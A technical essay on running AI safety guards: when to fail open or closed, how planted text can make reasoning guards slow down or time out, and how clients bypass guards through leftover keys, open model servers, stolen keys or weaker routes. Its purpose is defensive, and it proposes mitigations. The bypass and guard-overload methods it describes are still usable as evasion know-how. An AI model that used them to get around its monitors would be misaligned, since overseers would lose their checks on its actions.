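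The term "fail-safe" can also be confusing. OpenAI's library calls its default, in which the request continues, "Fail-Safe Mode" and the strict alternative "Fail-Secure Mode". This is the opposite of what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by "fail-safe", but it matches how locksmiths use the terms. A fail-safe door lock unlocks when the power goes out so that people can escape a fire, while a fail-secure lock stays locked.

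The fire exit also illustrates the case for failing open, which is strongest when a refusal could do more harm than an unchecked answer. Someone who asks a poison-advice service what to do about a swallowed cleaning product can't wait for a filter to recover. Failing open is also reasonable when the risk is low. For example, a recipe assistant would probably do little harm if it ran for an hour without its filter for rude language. Even when a filter fails open, the model can still refuse harmful requests itself.

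### A decision rule

An operator can choose between failing open and failing closed by comparing their expected losses. Let *q* be the share of requests that are harmful, *V* the value of serving a harmless request, *s* the share of harmful requests that the working guard catches, and *H* the harm done by a harmful request that gets through.

If the guard fails open, each request brings an average benefit of (1 − *q*)*V* and an average harm of *qH*. Failing closed gives up the benefit but doesn't prevent all the harm, because the sender can try again once the guard is working, and it will then miss a share 1 − *s*. Failing closed therefore prevents harm of *qsH* per request. Failing open is better when (1 − *q*)*V* is greater than *qsH*, or

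*q* / (1 − *q*) < *V* / (*sH*).

Suppose a harmless answer is worth $0.10, the guard catches 95% of harmful requests, and each one that gets through does $10,000 of harm. The limit for failing open is then 0.10 / 9,500, or one harmful request for every 95,000 harmless ones. The earlier service receives 100 harmful requests per million, or about one in 10,000, so it should fail closed. During 43 minutes of guard downtime, it would receive about 30,000 requests, three of them harmful. Failing closed would cost about $3,000 in lost answers, while failing open would cost about $28,500 in harm.

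The next table keeps the same catch rate and the same share of harmful requests and changes the invented values of *V* and *H*.

| Service | Value of a harmless answer | Harm per harmful request | Limit | Better choice at one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | $0.10 | $10,000 | 1 in 95,000 | Fail closed |
| Agent that makes payments | $0.50 | $100,000 | 1 in 190,000 | Fail closed |
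| Recipe assistant | $0.02 | $20 | 1 in 950 | Fail open |
| Poison-advice service | $200 | $10,000 | 1 in 48 | Fail open |

Users who can come back later lose only time when the service turns them away, so for them *V* should be the value lost to the delay, not the full value of the answer. This lowers the limit for most services, but not for urgent ones. The model's own refusals raise the limit. If the model would refuse half of the harmful requests by itself, the average harm halves and the chatbot's limit becomes one in 47,500.

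It is hard to show that the rate of harmful requests is below a limit as low as one in 95,000. If staff read a random sample of 10,000 requests and found none harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 3,300, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below the limit, they would need to read about 285,000 requests and find none harmful. An operator who can't check that many should fail closed when a single miss could do thousands of dollars of harm.

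### When attackers wait for an outage

The rule treats *q* as fixed, but attackers can raise it by saving their requests for a time when the guard is down. They can detect an outage by reading the vendor's status page or by regularly sending a request that the guard normally blocks. If an application passes Azure's error object on to its users, attackers can also see the outage there.

Suppose the service has one 43-minute guard outage a month, and attackers save a tenth of the month's 3,000 harmful requests for it. About 300 harmful requests then arrive along with 30,000 harmless ones. That is one harmful request per 100 harmless ones instead of one per 10,000, and it raises the expected harm from failing open from $28,500 to about $2.9 million. The recipe assistant, whose limit is one in 950, should now fail closed too, but the poison-advice service should still fail open.

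Operators should therefore apply the rule to the traffic they expect during an outage, which they may badly underestimate if they rely on past traffic. The length of the outage also matters. Few people could take advantage of a two-second failure, but the Moderation API's errors in November 2025 lasted about 36 hours. One compromise is to fail open for the first minute and closed after that, although an attacker with an automated probe could react within the minute. Attackers may also be able to cause timeouts themselves by overloading the guard, instead of waiting for an outage.

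Attackers also don't have to wait when the gap is permanent. In the experiment by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, text-only guards made almost no difference to attacks that used pictures. If a service lets pictures through because its filter can't read them, an attacker can put every harmful request in a picture. Harmful requests could then be far more common among pictures than in the traffic as a whole, so the service should refuse pictures or use a filter that can read them.

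### Reduced service

An operator has options between full service and none. While the guard is down, the operator can replace it with a simpler filter, give the model fewer tools, or hold answers until the guard returns.

If a backup filter catches a share *b* of harmful requests, using it instead of closing the service adds only the harm that the main guard would have caught and the backup misses. The limit becomes *V* / ((*s* − *b*)*H*). For the chatbot with one harmful request in 10,000, the backup would have to catch at least 85% to be worth using. A list of forbidden words is unlikely to catch that much across many kinds of harm, but a pattern for card numbers might detect them nearly as well as the main guard does. An operator could therefore keep some rules running and close only the parts of the service that need the main guard.

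The backup is useful only if it doesn't depend on whatever has failed. LiteLLM has a built-in check for sensitive data that needs no outside service. Instead of blocking matching requests, it sends them to a model on the company's own premises. A company whose main worry is data leaving its network could send all requests to that model while its main filter is down. Answers might be worse, but sensitive data such as card numbers wouldn't reach an outside provider.

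*Fewer tools.* Removing an agent's ability to send email, spend money or run commands lowers *H*. If this reduced the harm per request from $10,000 to $500, the chatbot's limit would rise to one in 4,750, and it could stay open at its usual rate of one in 10,000. Even if users found the reduced service only half as valuable, the limit would be one in 9,500, still just above the usual rate. A few waiting attackers would reverse that result.

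LiteLLM's allow-and-deny rules for tools could enforce the reduced permissions, since a gateway can check a list without calling a classifier. The operator has to write the reduced list in advance and test that it takes effect when the guard fails. The list may also have to exclude some read-only tools, because an agent that can search a customer database may reveal what it finds.

With *delayed release*, the gateway stores requests, or answers the model has already written, until the guard has checked them. This suits work that nobody is waiting for, such as overnight summaries or drafts of letters, but not conversations or urgent services. The guard also needs spare capacity to catch up. After 43 minutes of downtime, the service with one million requests a day would have a queue of about 30,000. If the guard could check 20% more than normal traffic, clearing the queue would take about three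 and a half hours. The operator should therefore release the most urgent requests first and drop those whose senders have given up.

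## Overloading the guard

Attackers who want to disable the guard may be able to cause an outage themselves, for example by giving it text that takes a very long time to check. This denies service through delay rather than false blocks. Even if the guard eventually reaches the right verdict, the agent or user has to wait for it, and so may everyone else who shares the guard.

### Why some guards have no fixed cost per check

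A language model does a similar amount of work for each token it writes. A guard that writes a single token therefore does a nearly fixed amount of work for an input of a given length, and the operator can limit that length. A guard that reasons in text keeps writing until it reaches a conclusion, so the number of tokens it writes can't be known in advance and depends partly on the text it is checking.

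Reasoning slows guards and uses more computation even on ordinary text. In tests for *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), guards took 0.019 seconds per check without reasoning. Unrestricted reasoning added 171% to that time, and reasoning limited to one sentence added 35%. The tenfold slowdown in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* means an operator would need ten times as many processors to handle the same traffic. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computation in some of the company's launches.

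Agents multiply the delay because their guards often check each action before it runs. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) puts a typical programming task at 15 to 30 actions. ShieldAgent, a guard for agents that operate a desktop computer, checks every action three times, which normally takes 12.4 seconds. A ten-action task therefore spends about two minutes on checks even without an attack. A hostile web page or file can also stay in the agent's context, where the guard reads it again at each later action.

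### A queue that grows without limit

Suppose a guard takes 0.1 seconds per check, handles one check at a time and receives five checks a second. It is busy 50% of the time. An attacker then makes 1% of the checks take 63 times as long, or 6.3 seconds each:

- Average time per check: 99% × 0.1 + 1% × 6.3 = 0.162 seconds
- Share of time busy: 5 × 0.162 = 81%

If 2% of checks are slow, the average check time rises to 0.224 seconds. The guard then receives 1.12 seconds of work every second, so the queue grows without limit. After an hour, a new request would wait about seven minutes. If the attack stopped then, the guard would need another 14 minutes to catch up.

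Users notice the attack well before the guard reaches its capacity. If requests arrive at random and the guard takes them in order, then

average wait before a check starts = *λE* / (2(1 − *ρ*)),

where *λ* is the number of checks per second, *E* the average of the squared check times, and *ρ* the share of time the guard is busy. Squaring gives a few very long checks a large effect.

| Share of checks that are slow | Average time per check | Guard busy | Average wait before a check starts |
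|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 s | 50% | 0.05 s |
| 0.5% | 0.131 s | 66% | 1.5 s |
| 1% | 0.162 s | 81% | 5.4 s |
| 1.5% | 0.193 s | 97% | 43 s |
| 2% | 0.224 s | Over capacity | Grows without limit |

When 1% of checks are slow, the average check takes 62% longer, but the average wait is about 107 times as long. The guard reaches its capacity when 1.6% of checks are slow, or about one slow check every 12 seconds. A guard with 100 times the capacity and 100 times the traffic reaches its limit at the same percentage, but the attacker would have to cause about eight slow checks a second.

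### Slowdowns across eight models and four kinds of agent

Zhou and colleagues planted text in material that agents read while working, such as web pages, files and messages from other agents. Their attacker could not see or change the guard, or choose the user's task. They developed the text against one open guard model, TS-Guard-8B, and then tried it on other guards.

Across eight models, including TS-Guard-8B, the guard's reasoning grew 13 to 63 times longer than it was for harmless text of the same length, so a longer input does not explain the increase. Six earlier methods of slowing language models had little effect on guards. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, they lengthened the reasoning by 11 to 20%, while the new text made it 27.7 times as long. One of the six came from *OverThink* (2025), which targets reasoning models in general. That paper points out that such attacks also raise costs, because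 providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads.

The researchers then tested complete agent systems. The peak delay was 148-fold, in a system where several agents passed messages to one another through NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. A single check took 731 seconds, and could hold up a service for just over 12 minutes. Average delays in that system were much smaller, at 10.3-fold when the text arrived in a tool's output, 8.0-fold in a message from another agent and 1.6-fold in the user's own instructions. The increase in token use also varied by subject, averaging 12.3-fold in healthcare tasks but only 1.3-fold in legal ones. The averages are a better guide than the peak to how much extra capacity an operator would need.

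In one arrangement, four worker agents shared a guard that handled one check at a time. When one worker received the planted text, throughput fell 23.3% and the other three workers waited 113 to 146 seconds. A guard that ran several checks at once might have let them continue.

The programming agent, OpenHands, has no separate guard, so the model that does the work also rates the risk of each action. Text in a project's introductory file raised the time spent on these ratings from about 138 seconds to more than 59 minutes for a 15-action task. The file would affect everyone who later ran an agent on the project. This result may rest on very few cases, because the paper describes 20 tasks but counts successes out of three.

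### Ten shopping tasks

The web-agent experiment tested what happens when the operator limits the guard's time. The researchers built a ten-page online shop and gave an agent ten tasks, such as searching for products, filling a cart and checking out. GPT-4o-mini drove the agent, and a guard called WebGuard rated the risk of every action. They ran all ten tasks under four conditions: no planted text, planted text with no set timeout, planted text with a 30-second timeout that allowed the action, and planted text with a 30-second timeout that blocked it.

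| Condition | Tasks completed | Guard's time per step | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted text | 5 of 10 | 1.28 s | 0 |
| Planted text, no set timeout | 4 of 10 | 35.28 s | 5 |
| Planted text, timeout allows | 6 of 10 | 22.30 s | 17 |
| Planted text, timeout blocks | 3 of 10 | 57.51 s | 34 |

Without a set timeout, the guard took about 28 times as long per step and used 39 times as many tokens per task. The slowest task, a checkout, took 15 steps and nearly 22 minutes of checking.

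When timeouts were set to allow the action, 17 checks timed out and their actions went ahead without a verdict. Ten of them came from the 11 steps of one checkout, in which the agent entered payment details and placed an order. The order was harmless because it was part of the assigned task, so the experiment shows that a payment can go through unreviewed, but it doesn't show a harmful one doing so. Zhou and colleagues do report that the guard in the multi-agent system passed malicious content once its reasoning had used up the output limit, but they don't say how often this happened.

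When timeouts blocked the action, the system refused 34 of 55 actions. These were ordinary steps in shopping tasks, so the planted text had stopped legitimate work.

The delays are far too large to be chance, but the differences in completed tasks may well be. The scores range from 3 to 6 tasks in steps of one. Even the largest gap, between 6 and 3, would arise about 37% of the time if the conditions made no difference and the runs were independent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that allowing timed-out actions raised the score above the baseline because it avoided some of the guard's false blocks. This explains the gain only if the guard was already blocking harmless actions before anyone planted text.

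Some of the timings are also hard to interpret. The average of 57.51 seconds per step is longer than the 30-second timeout, so it must include something besides one timed-out check, such as a retry. Five checks timed out even when no timeout was set, so some other limit must have ended them.

The slowdown depended heavily on the model behind the guard. The same planted text slowed WebGuard 27.6-fold on GPT-4o-mini, 6.9-fold on DeepSeek-R1 and 2.8-fold on Qwen3.5-9B. At a 2.8-fold slowdown, a check that normally takes 1.28 seconds would take 3.6 seconds, too short to trigger a 30-second timeout.

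Several of the models in the study are small or old by late 2026, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Zhou and colleagues argue that stronger models would be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more faithfully. Their results don't establish this, because the study did not compare weaker and stronger versions of the same model, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, slowed much less than GPT-4o-mini. They also tested no production system, choosing OpenHands because commercial programming agents don't reveal their guards' output.

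### Whether every timeout leaves the defender losing

Zhou and colleagues conclude that with any fixed timeout, "the attacker wins regardless of which failure mode the defender chooses". If an action is allowed when its check times out, the action goes unchecked, and if it is blocked, the agent can't do its work. This conclusion is right about a single poisoned check when those are the only two outcomes, but it is much less informative about how large the loss is or who bears it.

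The two outcomes are rarely equally bad, and an operator can choose between them by comparing losses, as for an outage. A timeout also gives additional evidence. If checks time out on only one page, that page is suspect, and blocking payments there may be close to the right verdict. If the attacker owns the page, the attacker's own site mainly loses some visitors. The loss is greater when an outsider has planted the text that causes the timeouts in a product review on an honest shop's site, or in a file that a whole team needs.

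A timeout also protects other users, even when it makes the poisoned request fail. In the queue example, suppose the operator ends every check after one second. If 2% of checks are slow, the guard is then busy 59% of the time instead of over capacity, and the average wait is 0.18 seconds. The attacker would have to slow 11% of checks instead of 1.6% to make the queue grow without limit.

Zhou and colleagues tested limits of this kind, but some were loose. The longest checks in the multi-agent system hit an output limit at about 82,000 tokens, while a normal check used about 700. A limit of 2,000 tokens would have cut a 12-minute check to about 18 seconds, if time rises in proportion to tokens. But a tight limit may also cut off useful reasoning. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) notes that existing ways of shortening reasoning don't identify whether a model is still reflecting or only repeating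 itself, and proposes a monitor that does. Such a monitor may also work on guards, because Zhou and colleagues found that a guard stuck in a loop was half as uncertain about its next token as one reasoning normally.

Cloudflare learned the value of limiting a filter's computation after an outage caused by a filter that used no language model. On 2 July 2019, a new rule in its web firewall used up the processors that handled web traffic across its network. Graham-Cumming (2019) reports in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* that traffic fell by 80% and that the outage lasted 27 minutes. The rule contained a text pattern that the software could match in many ways. With a simplified version of the pattern, text about seven times as long took 24 times as many steps to check.

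Nobody had attacked Cloudflare, and the rule was in a test mode that blocked nothing. A guard that only records its verdicts can therefore still stop a service if requests have to wait for it. Some weeks earlier, engineers had mistakenly removed a limit on processor use, and the tests checked only whether rules gave the right verdicts. Cloudflare restored the limit within days, and planned to add timing to its tests and switch to matching software with guaranteed running times. Language models that reason in text have no guaranteed running time, so the operator has to limit how long they run.

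#### Quotas and separate queues

The study did not test separate quotas for each customer. Suppose ten customers each send the guard one check every two seconds, and all the slow checks (2% of the total) come from one of them. That customer needs 67% of the guard's time and the other nine together need 45%, for a total of 112%. If a quota limits each customer to 20%, the total is at most 65%, so the guard can still serve the other nine while the poisoned customer's queue grows.

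The quota has to count processing time, because this customer sends no more requests than the others. The guard must also be able to interrupt a long check or run several at once. Otherwise a single slow check still holds everyone up for 6.3 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues didn't test isolating suspect jobs, in which an operator stops any check after half a second, five times the normal length, and starts it again on a second server. With 2% of checks slow, the main server would be busy 54% of the time and the second 63%, and the average wait at the main server would be 0.08 seconds. If the share of slow checks rose above about 3%, the second queue would grow without limit, but the main server would be busy only 56% of the time. Adding the second server to the same queue would protect ordinary requests less well, because slow checks could occupy both servers.

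Quotas or isolation protect everyone else who shares the guard, but not the agent that read the planted text, whose poisoned request still gets a late verdict or none.

#### Guards that write little or nothing

Short verdicts of fixed length remove the cause of the delay. The study tested this only indirectly, through ShieldAgent, which is trained to write a brief analysis and a label. Planted text alone did not slow it much. It produced 18 times as many tokens only when the researchers also forced it to continue past its normal stopping point. That requires control over the software that runs the guard, which the attacker defined elsewhere in the paper doesn't have. An operator can also enforce the limit outside the model by accepting one token and ignoring the rest.

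Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a guard loses when it gives a short verdict without written reasoning. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a guard trained to give its verdict directly matched one trained to reason first on the same base model. When the reasoning guard wrote its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), individual text verdicts changed in 2.5% of cases, and longer reasoning was no more likely to be correct. But *Safety Through Reasoning* found that reasoning helped guards apply policies they had not trained on, and OpenAI recommends it for new or subtle kinds of harm. An operator whose policy rarely changes therefore loses less by giving up written reasoning than one who rewrites the policy every week.

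Non-generative classifiers write no text, so the computation they need depends on the length of the input. A small classifier in *ChannelGuard* (2026), which screens messages between agents, took about 5 milliseconds per check. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) tested classifiers that read a model's activations and reported high accuracy on several sets of harmful text. Zhou and colleagues tested a non-generative classifier only as a filter in front of the guard. It gave their attack text a probability below 0.1% of being an attack, so it would have passed the text to the guard. A classifier in the guard's place would not have slowed down in the same way, but it might have missed actions whose harm depends on context.

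#### Reasoning only when needed

Operators can use a quick check to decide what a slower one reviews. OpenAI uses small classifiers to select what its reasoning guard reviews, and in some cases runs that guard in the background so the user doesn't have to wait for it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guard that approves a programming agent's actions in place of the user. Its first stage writes a single token, and only the actions it flags go to a second stage that reasons. File reads and edits inside the project skip the guard, so each task needs fewer checks.

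On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage made the guard slower and, on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. Written reasoning made a large difference in these tests, although Anthropic had told the first stage to err on the side of blocking.

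Anthropic also removes tool results, such as the contents of web pages, from what this guard reads. The company did this to prevent manipulated verdicts, and the removal also keeps planted text from reaching the reasoning stage directly. Zhou and colleagues compare auto mode with OpenHands, where one model does the work and rates its own risk. Anthropic describes a separate classifier that reads less, so the OpenHands result may not carry over. Some risk remains because planted text can influence the agent's commands, which the guard does read.

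Unlike the system in the shopping experiment, auto mode can return decisions to the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code denies an action if the server's check times out. If the guard blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and asks the user to decide. A user can approve a legitimate purchase that the guard was too slow to check. But users accepted 93% of permission prompts before auto mode existed, so an attacker who forces many decisions back to them may get careless approvals.

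## Direct calls: whether clients can go around the guard

A direct call reaches the model without passing through the guard, so the caller doesn't need to deceive the guard or slow it down. Some callers bypass it unknowingly. For example, a developer might copy an old settings file that still contains the provider's address and key.

### Four conditions

Nobody can avoid a proxy if four conditions hold:

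1. *Credential.* Only the proxy holds a key that the model's server accepts. If an application still has a provider key from before the company installed the proxy, it can call the provider directly, and the provider will treat the call as normal.
2. *Route.* Clients have no way to reach the model's server except through the proxy. If they do, anyone with a working key can use it from a laptop at home.
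3. *Server.* The model's server refuses every connection that doesn't come from the proxy. If it accepts others and asks for no key, anyone who finds its address can use the model.
4. *Content.* The guard checks every message, file type and tool result. If it skips some, harmful text can go through the proxy itself in a form that the guard doesn't read, such as a picture.

The third condition is the strongest protection against direct calls. A server that accepts connections only from the proxy will refuse any other client, even one that has both a key and a route. A company can set this up on a server it runs, but a commercial provider has to accept connections from all its customers. With a provider, the company has to rely on the first two conditions or on any restrictions the provider offers for its account.

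All four conditions concern one server, so they don't stop a client from using a different model or another copy of the same one. A client who calls the same model directly gets everything the guard was meant to withhold, but one who switches to a weaker model may get much less.

### Websites that answered behind their proxies

Website owners have used protective proxies for much longer than AI companies, and many of them neglected the third condition. The simplest way to install such a proxy is to change the site's DNS record so that the site's name leads visitors to the proxy. The web server may still answer anyone who knows its IP address. *Maneuvering Around Clouds* (Vissers, Van Goethem et al., 2015) tested 17,877 sites behind five such services and found that 71.5% could be reached directly.

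Vissers and colleagues counted a site as exposed only if its own address returned the same page as the proxy, and found no errors when they checked 250 cases by hand. They left out sites that had used a service for less than six months, since these might only have been trying it. The share of exposed sites ranged from 52% to 92% across the five services, but a single company that holds unused domain names accounted for most of the exposed sites at the service with 92%. They consider the overall share of 71.5% a lower bound, because an attacker interested in one site could search for its address more thoroughly.

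The researchers' main remedy is a firewall that accepts connections only from the proxy. Such a firewall would have made their test fail, so the exposed sites can't have had a working one. The researchers asked owners of vulnerable sites why they didn't, but nobody replied. The researchers suggest that owners either didn't know about the risk or found it hard to list every address that needed access.

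The figure is more than ten years old and comes from websites, so it doesn't show how many AI guards people can avoid today. But an operator can easily make the same mistake with a model by giving clients the address of a new guard while leaving the model reachable at its old address.

### Five cases

Whether the conditions can hold depends mainly on who controls the model's server and who can get a key to it.

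| Case | Condition that fails | Whom a guard still covers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with their own provider keys | Credential, and usually route | Staff who use the company's gateway |
| Self-hosted server open to the internet | Server | Clients that go through the proxy anyway |
| Provider that filters every API call | None of the first three | Everyone who uses that provider's models |
| Consumer app with different filters from the API | Content, on the weaker route | Users of each route, to different degrees |
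| Downloaded open weights | All four | People who choose to run a guard |

#### Staff with their own keys

A company that keeps its provider keys in a gateway controls its own account, but any employee can open a private one. The company can forbid employees to use private accounts for work and block providers' addresses on the office network, but it can't block them on an employee's own phone.

Employees also build their own AI applications, which may connect to email, financial records and internal databases. In *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, Sabin (2026) reports that this makes it harder for companies to know what software their staff use. Zakir Durumeric, the chief executive of Censys, a firm that scans the internet for exposed systems, told her that companies were struggling to keep track even before employees began building these applications. This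 is plausible, but Durumeric's firm works on the problem, and his comment doesn't show how often staff avoid a guard.

Every way of measuring unsanctioned use misses some of it. Staff may not admit to it in a survey, network logs don't cover private phones, and expense claims don't cover free accounts. A company can combine two records to estimate how many users both miss. Suppose 120 employees who use outside AI services appear in network logs, 50 appear in expense claims, and 30 appear in both. The logs include 60% of the claimants. If they also include 60% of all users, there are 200 users, of whom only 140 appear in either record. The true total is probably higher, because people who openly claim the expense are also more likely to use the office network.

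#### Model servers open to the internet

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that it accepts connections only from the same computer by default, but its local interface requires no login. If an operator opens that interface to the internet, strangers can use the models and add new ones. A guard that the operator has set up for staff doesn't check the strangers' requests, because they go directly to the server.

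Counts of exposed AI systems in 2026 range from under 8,000 to nearly 268,000, largely because researchers counted different things. The highest count, published by Censys in July, covered systems running 44 AI-related products and was up 63% in nine months. It included nearly 114,000 installations of n8n, a tool for automating office work, so a large share of the total were not model servers. Sabin notes that the findings don't establish whether attackers could exploit these systems.

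SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, counted only Ollama servers and found 175,108 over 293 days. More than a third were observed only once. About 23,000, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for 76% of all observations. A stranger could therefore reach far fewer servers on a given day than the total suggests.

On 10 November 2026 the security firm Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers. Germany had the most, with 17%, and China had 15%. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) reports that China had just over 30% in the SentinelLABS count. The two scans probably covered different parts of the internet as well as different periods, so Rapid7's lower count doesn't show that operators have been closing their servers.

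*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% had a standard web login in front, though some of the others may have asked for a password within the application itself. The counts don't show how many operators had a guard for outsiders to bypass, and many probably had none.

Strangers use open servers. Rapid7 found traces of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 (54.8%), mainly models that visitors had added. Some traces from June were still there in November. The true share may be higher, because visitors can delete what they add. Pillar Security also found that criminals have searched for open servers, tested the quality of their answers and resold access at a discount, according to The Hacker News.

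An open server can also let strangers use the operator's credential without seeing it. Of the servers, 79% listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the operator had signed in, a stranger could have used the operator's cloud account through the server. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models, so it doesn't know how many operators had signed in.

The danger is greater when a model can act. More than 48% of the servers in the SentinelLABS count advertised support for tools, although this doesn't prove that anyone had connected tools to them. The security firm Intruder reports clearer cases in The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026), which describes more than 90 exposed systems for building chatbots and agents, in sectors including government and finance. An outsider could have changed how these systems worked or redirected their traffic. Intruder also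 found that many AI projects come with login switched off.

Even a careful operator can leave a server open by accident. An operator who follows Ollama's own example for Docker, a program for running software in containers, makes Ollama reachable from other machines. Blocking the traffic in ufw, a Linux firewall tool, doesn't help because Docker routes the traffic around it. Cornelißen recommends limiting the port to the local machine and then testing the server from a different network. The test is needed because the firewall's settings would look correct even if the server were exposed.

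#### A provider that filters every call

Clients can't go around a filter that the provider runs inside its own service. As of March 2025, Microsoft applied a default filter to every Azure OpenAI model except Whisper, which transcribes speech. Customers could adjust the filter, but they needed Microsoft's approval to turn off part or all of it. Only "managed customers" could apply for full control, and no new customers could join that group.

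The rule was still in place that December, according to a moderator's reply in *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots* (Rehman, 2025), a thread on Microsoft's support forum. Rehman complained that the filter sometimes blocked phone numbers that his company's bots needed, which left gaps in transcripts and text messages. The moderator advised him to try a milder custom filter first and then apply for an exemption. Customers who can't remove a guard therefore can't fully correct its false blocks either.

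Azure required less filtering than it applied by default. The default filter blocked violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content of medium or high severity, but any customer could set it to block only high severity. Any customer could also switch off the detector for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. A separate check for hostile instructions hidden in documents was off unless the customer turned it on. Someone who knew only that an application ran on Azure could therefore assume at most that high-severity content was blocked, provided the customer had no exemption and the filter was running.

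Provider-side filtering is also the only kind in this list that still applies when someone steals a customer's key, because a thief who calls the provider directly bypasses only the customer's own guard. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that a group was using its customers' Azure OpenAI keys to generate prohibited content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The group had collected the keys from public websites.

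Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024. Masada announced the case in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, accusing them of developing tools to bypass the safety measures of AI services. A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) then named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It describes a network in which some members wrote the tools, others adapted and supplied them, and customers used them to make content, including non-consensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft later said investigators were referring other people to law enforcement.

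These are a plaintiff's allegations rather than court findings. If they are true, they show a limit of provider-side filtering. The thieves could bypass a customer's proxy but not Microsoft's filter, yet they still obtained harmful images. Complete mediation ensures that every request is checked, but the check can still be wrong.

#### Different filters on different routes

A provider might filter its consumer app more strictly than its API, for example because children use the app and API developers can add their own safeguards. A user whose request the app blocks could then get an API key and send the same request to the same model. If the app's filter catches 95% of such requests and the API's catches 60%, a user who knows this can use the API and face only the 60% filter.

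Azure's adjustable thresholds can have the same effect, since two companies' chatbots may run the same model behind different filters. Intruder reports that people already use companies' chatbots to get free access to capable models without leaving a record in their own accounts.

The same filter can also cover different material depending on how it is connected. Model Armor's connection to Gemini Enterprise, an assistant for companies, scans documents but not the images inside them, according to Google Cloud. Some Model Armor connections also check material that the model collects, such as web search results. An attacker who can hide text in a web page would prefer a connection without that check.

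Operators can find these gaps by sending the same test prompts and files through every route. Some differences are reasonable, since a service for adults may allow language that a children's app blocks. But if the provider wants to deny everyone help with a weapon, the weakest route determines how well it succeeds.

#### Downloaded models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs the server, holds the credentials and decides what to check, so none of the four conditions can bind that person. SentinelLABS compares weights to ordinary software, which people can copy, modify and build into systems that the developer never sees. At least 201 servers in its count ran standard instructions that tell the model to ignore its safety rules. That is only about 0.1% of the total, but the researchers could count only instructions that a server revealed, and anyone who does this in private has no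 reason to open the server to the internet.

A company that hosts an open-weight model for its staff, by contrast, controls the server, so it can make staff go through a guard. Administrators can still get around the guard because they can log in to the machine that runs the model.

A guard on a capable model prevents harm only if users can't get equally useful help from a downloaded model they run themselves. The exposed servers mostly offered small models, most commonly with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the model formats were heavily compressed. Rapid7 also found models named after GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus on 1,190 servers, but these were probably renamed small models. Someone who switched from a guarded commercial model to one of these servers would probably get weaker help.

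### Whether people who mean harm are the only ones who matter

Critics sometimes argue that a filter is worthless if people can avoid it, because anyone who intends harm will bypass it, so the filter checks only well-meaning users.

This leaves out harm that no user intends. An employee who pastes customers' card numbers into a chatbot by mistake isn't trying to get around the guard, and would probably be glad to be blocked. The same is true of a user whose agent opens a hostile web page. The attacker who wrote the page didn't choose how the user's requests are routed, so if they normally go through the guard, the guard will scan the page.

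Agents that can open their own network connections are a partial exception. Hostile text might cause such an agent to send data to another service without going through the guard, even when its user is cooperative. The operator should therefore restrict the agent's network access as it would an untrusted user's.

If a guard catches a share *s* of the harmful requests it checks, and a share *b* of all harmful requests go around it, it stops *s*(1 − *b*) of the total. The value of *b* depends on who causes the harm, though the critics assume it is close to 1. In an invented example, a guard catches 95% of the harmful requests it checks, and 10% of accidentally harmful requests and 90% of deliberately harmful ones go around it. The guard then stops 85.5% of the accidental ones and 9.5% of the deliberate ones.

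| Harmful requests per day | Reach the guard | Stopped | Stopped if nobody could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 accidental, 20 deliberate | 72 + 2 = 74 | 70 | 95 |
| 20 accidental, 80 deliberate | 18 + 8 = 26 | 25 | 95 |

In the first row the guard keeps about three quarters of its value. But if a deliberate request does 50 times as much harm as an accidental one, that guard prevents only 15% of the total harm, compared with 95% if nobody could avoid it. The critics are therefore largely right about guards that have to constrain their users, such as one meant to deny help with weapons or stop an employee from stealing data, but wrong about guards that mainly catch mistakes and hostile documents.

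A guard that users can go around has some value even against deliberate misuse. Some people will give up when they see a refusal. And if an employee sends out a customer list from a private account after the company's guard has blocked it, they can't easily claim it was an accident.

The guard's errors affect how many people avoid it, as when Hugging Face's staff switched to another model. A stricter guard may therefore catch more of the harmful requests it checks but lead more of the cooperative users to take an unchecked route. In the first row, if a stricter guard caught 98% of the harmful requests it checked but 25% of the accidental harm went around it, it would stop 61 requests instead of 70.

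### Closing the routes

The simplest remedy is to keep provider keys only in the proxy. The operator cancels every existing key, creates new ones for the proxy and gives applications virtual keys that work only at the proxy. To check that this worked, the operator can compare the provider's bill with the proxy's log. If the provider charges for 1,040,000 requests and the log contains 1,000,000, about 40,000 requests used the company's account without passing through the proxy. This check doesn't detect staff who use private accounts, and the proxy can still leak the keys, as LiteLLM's flaws showed.

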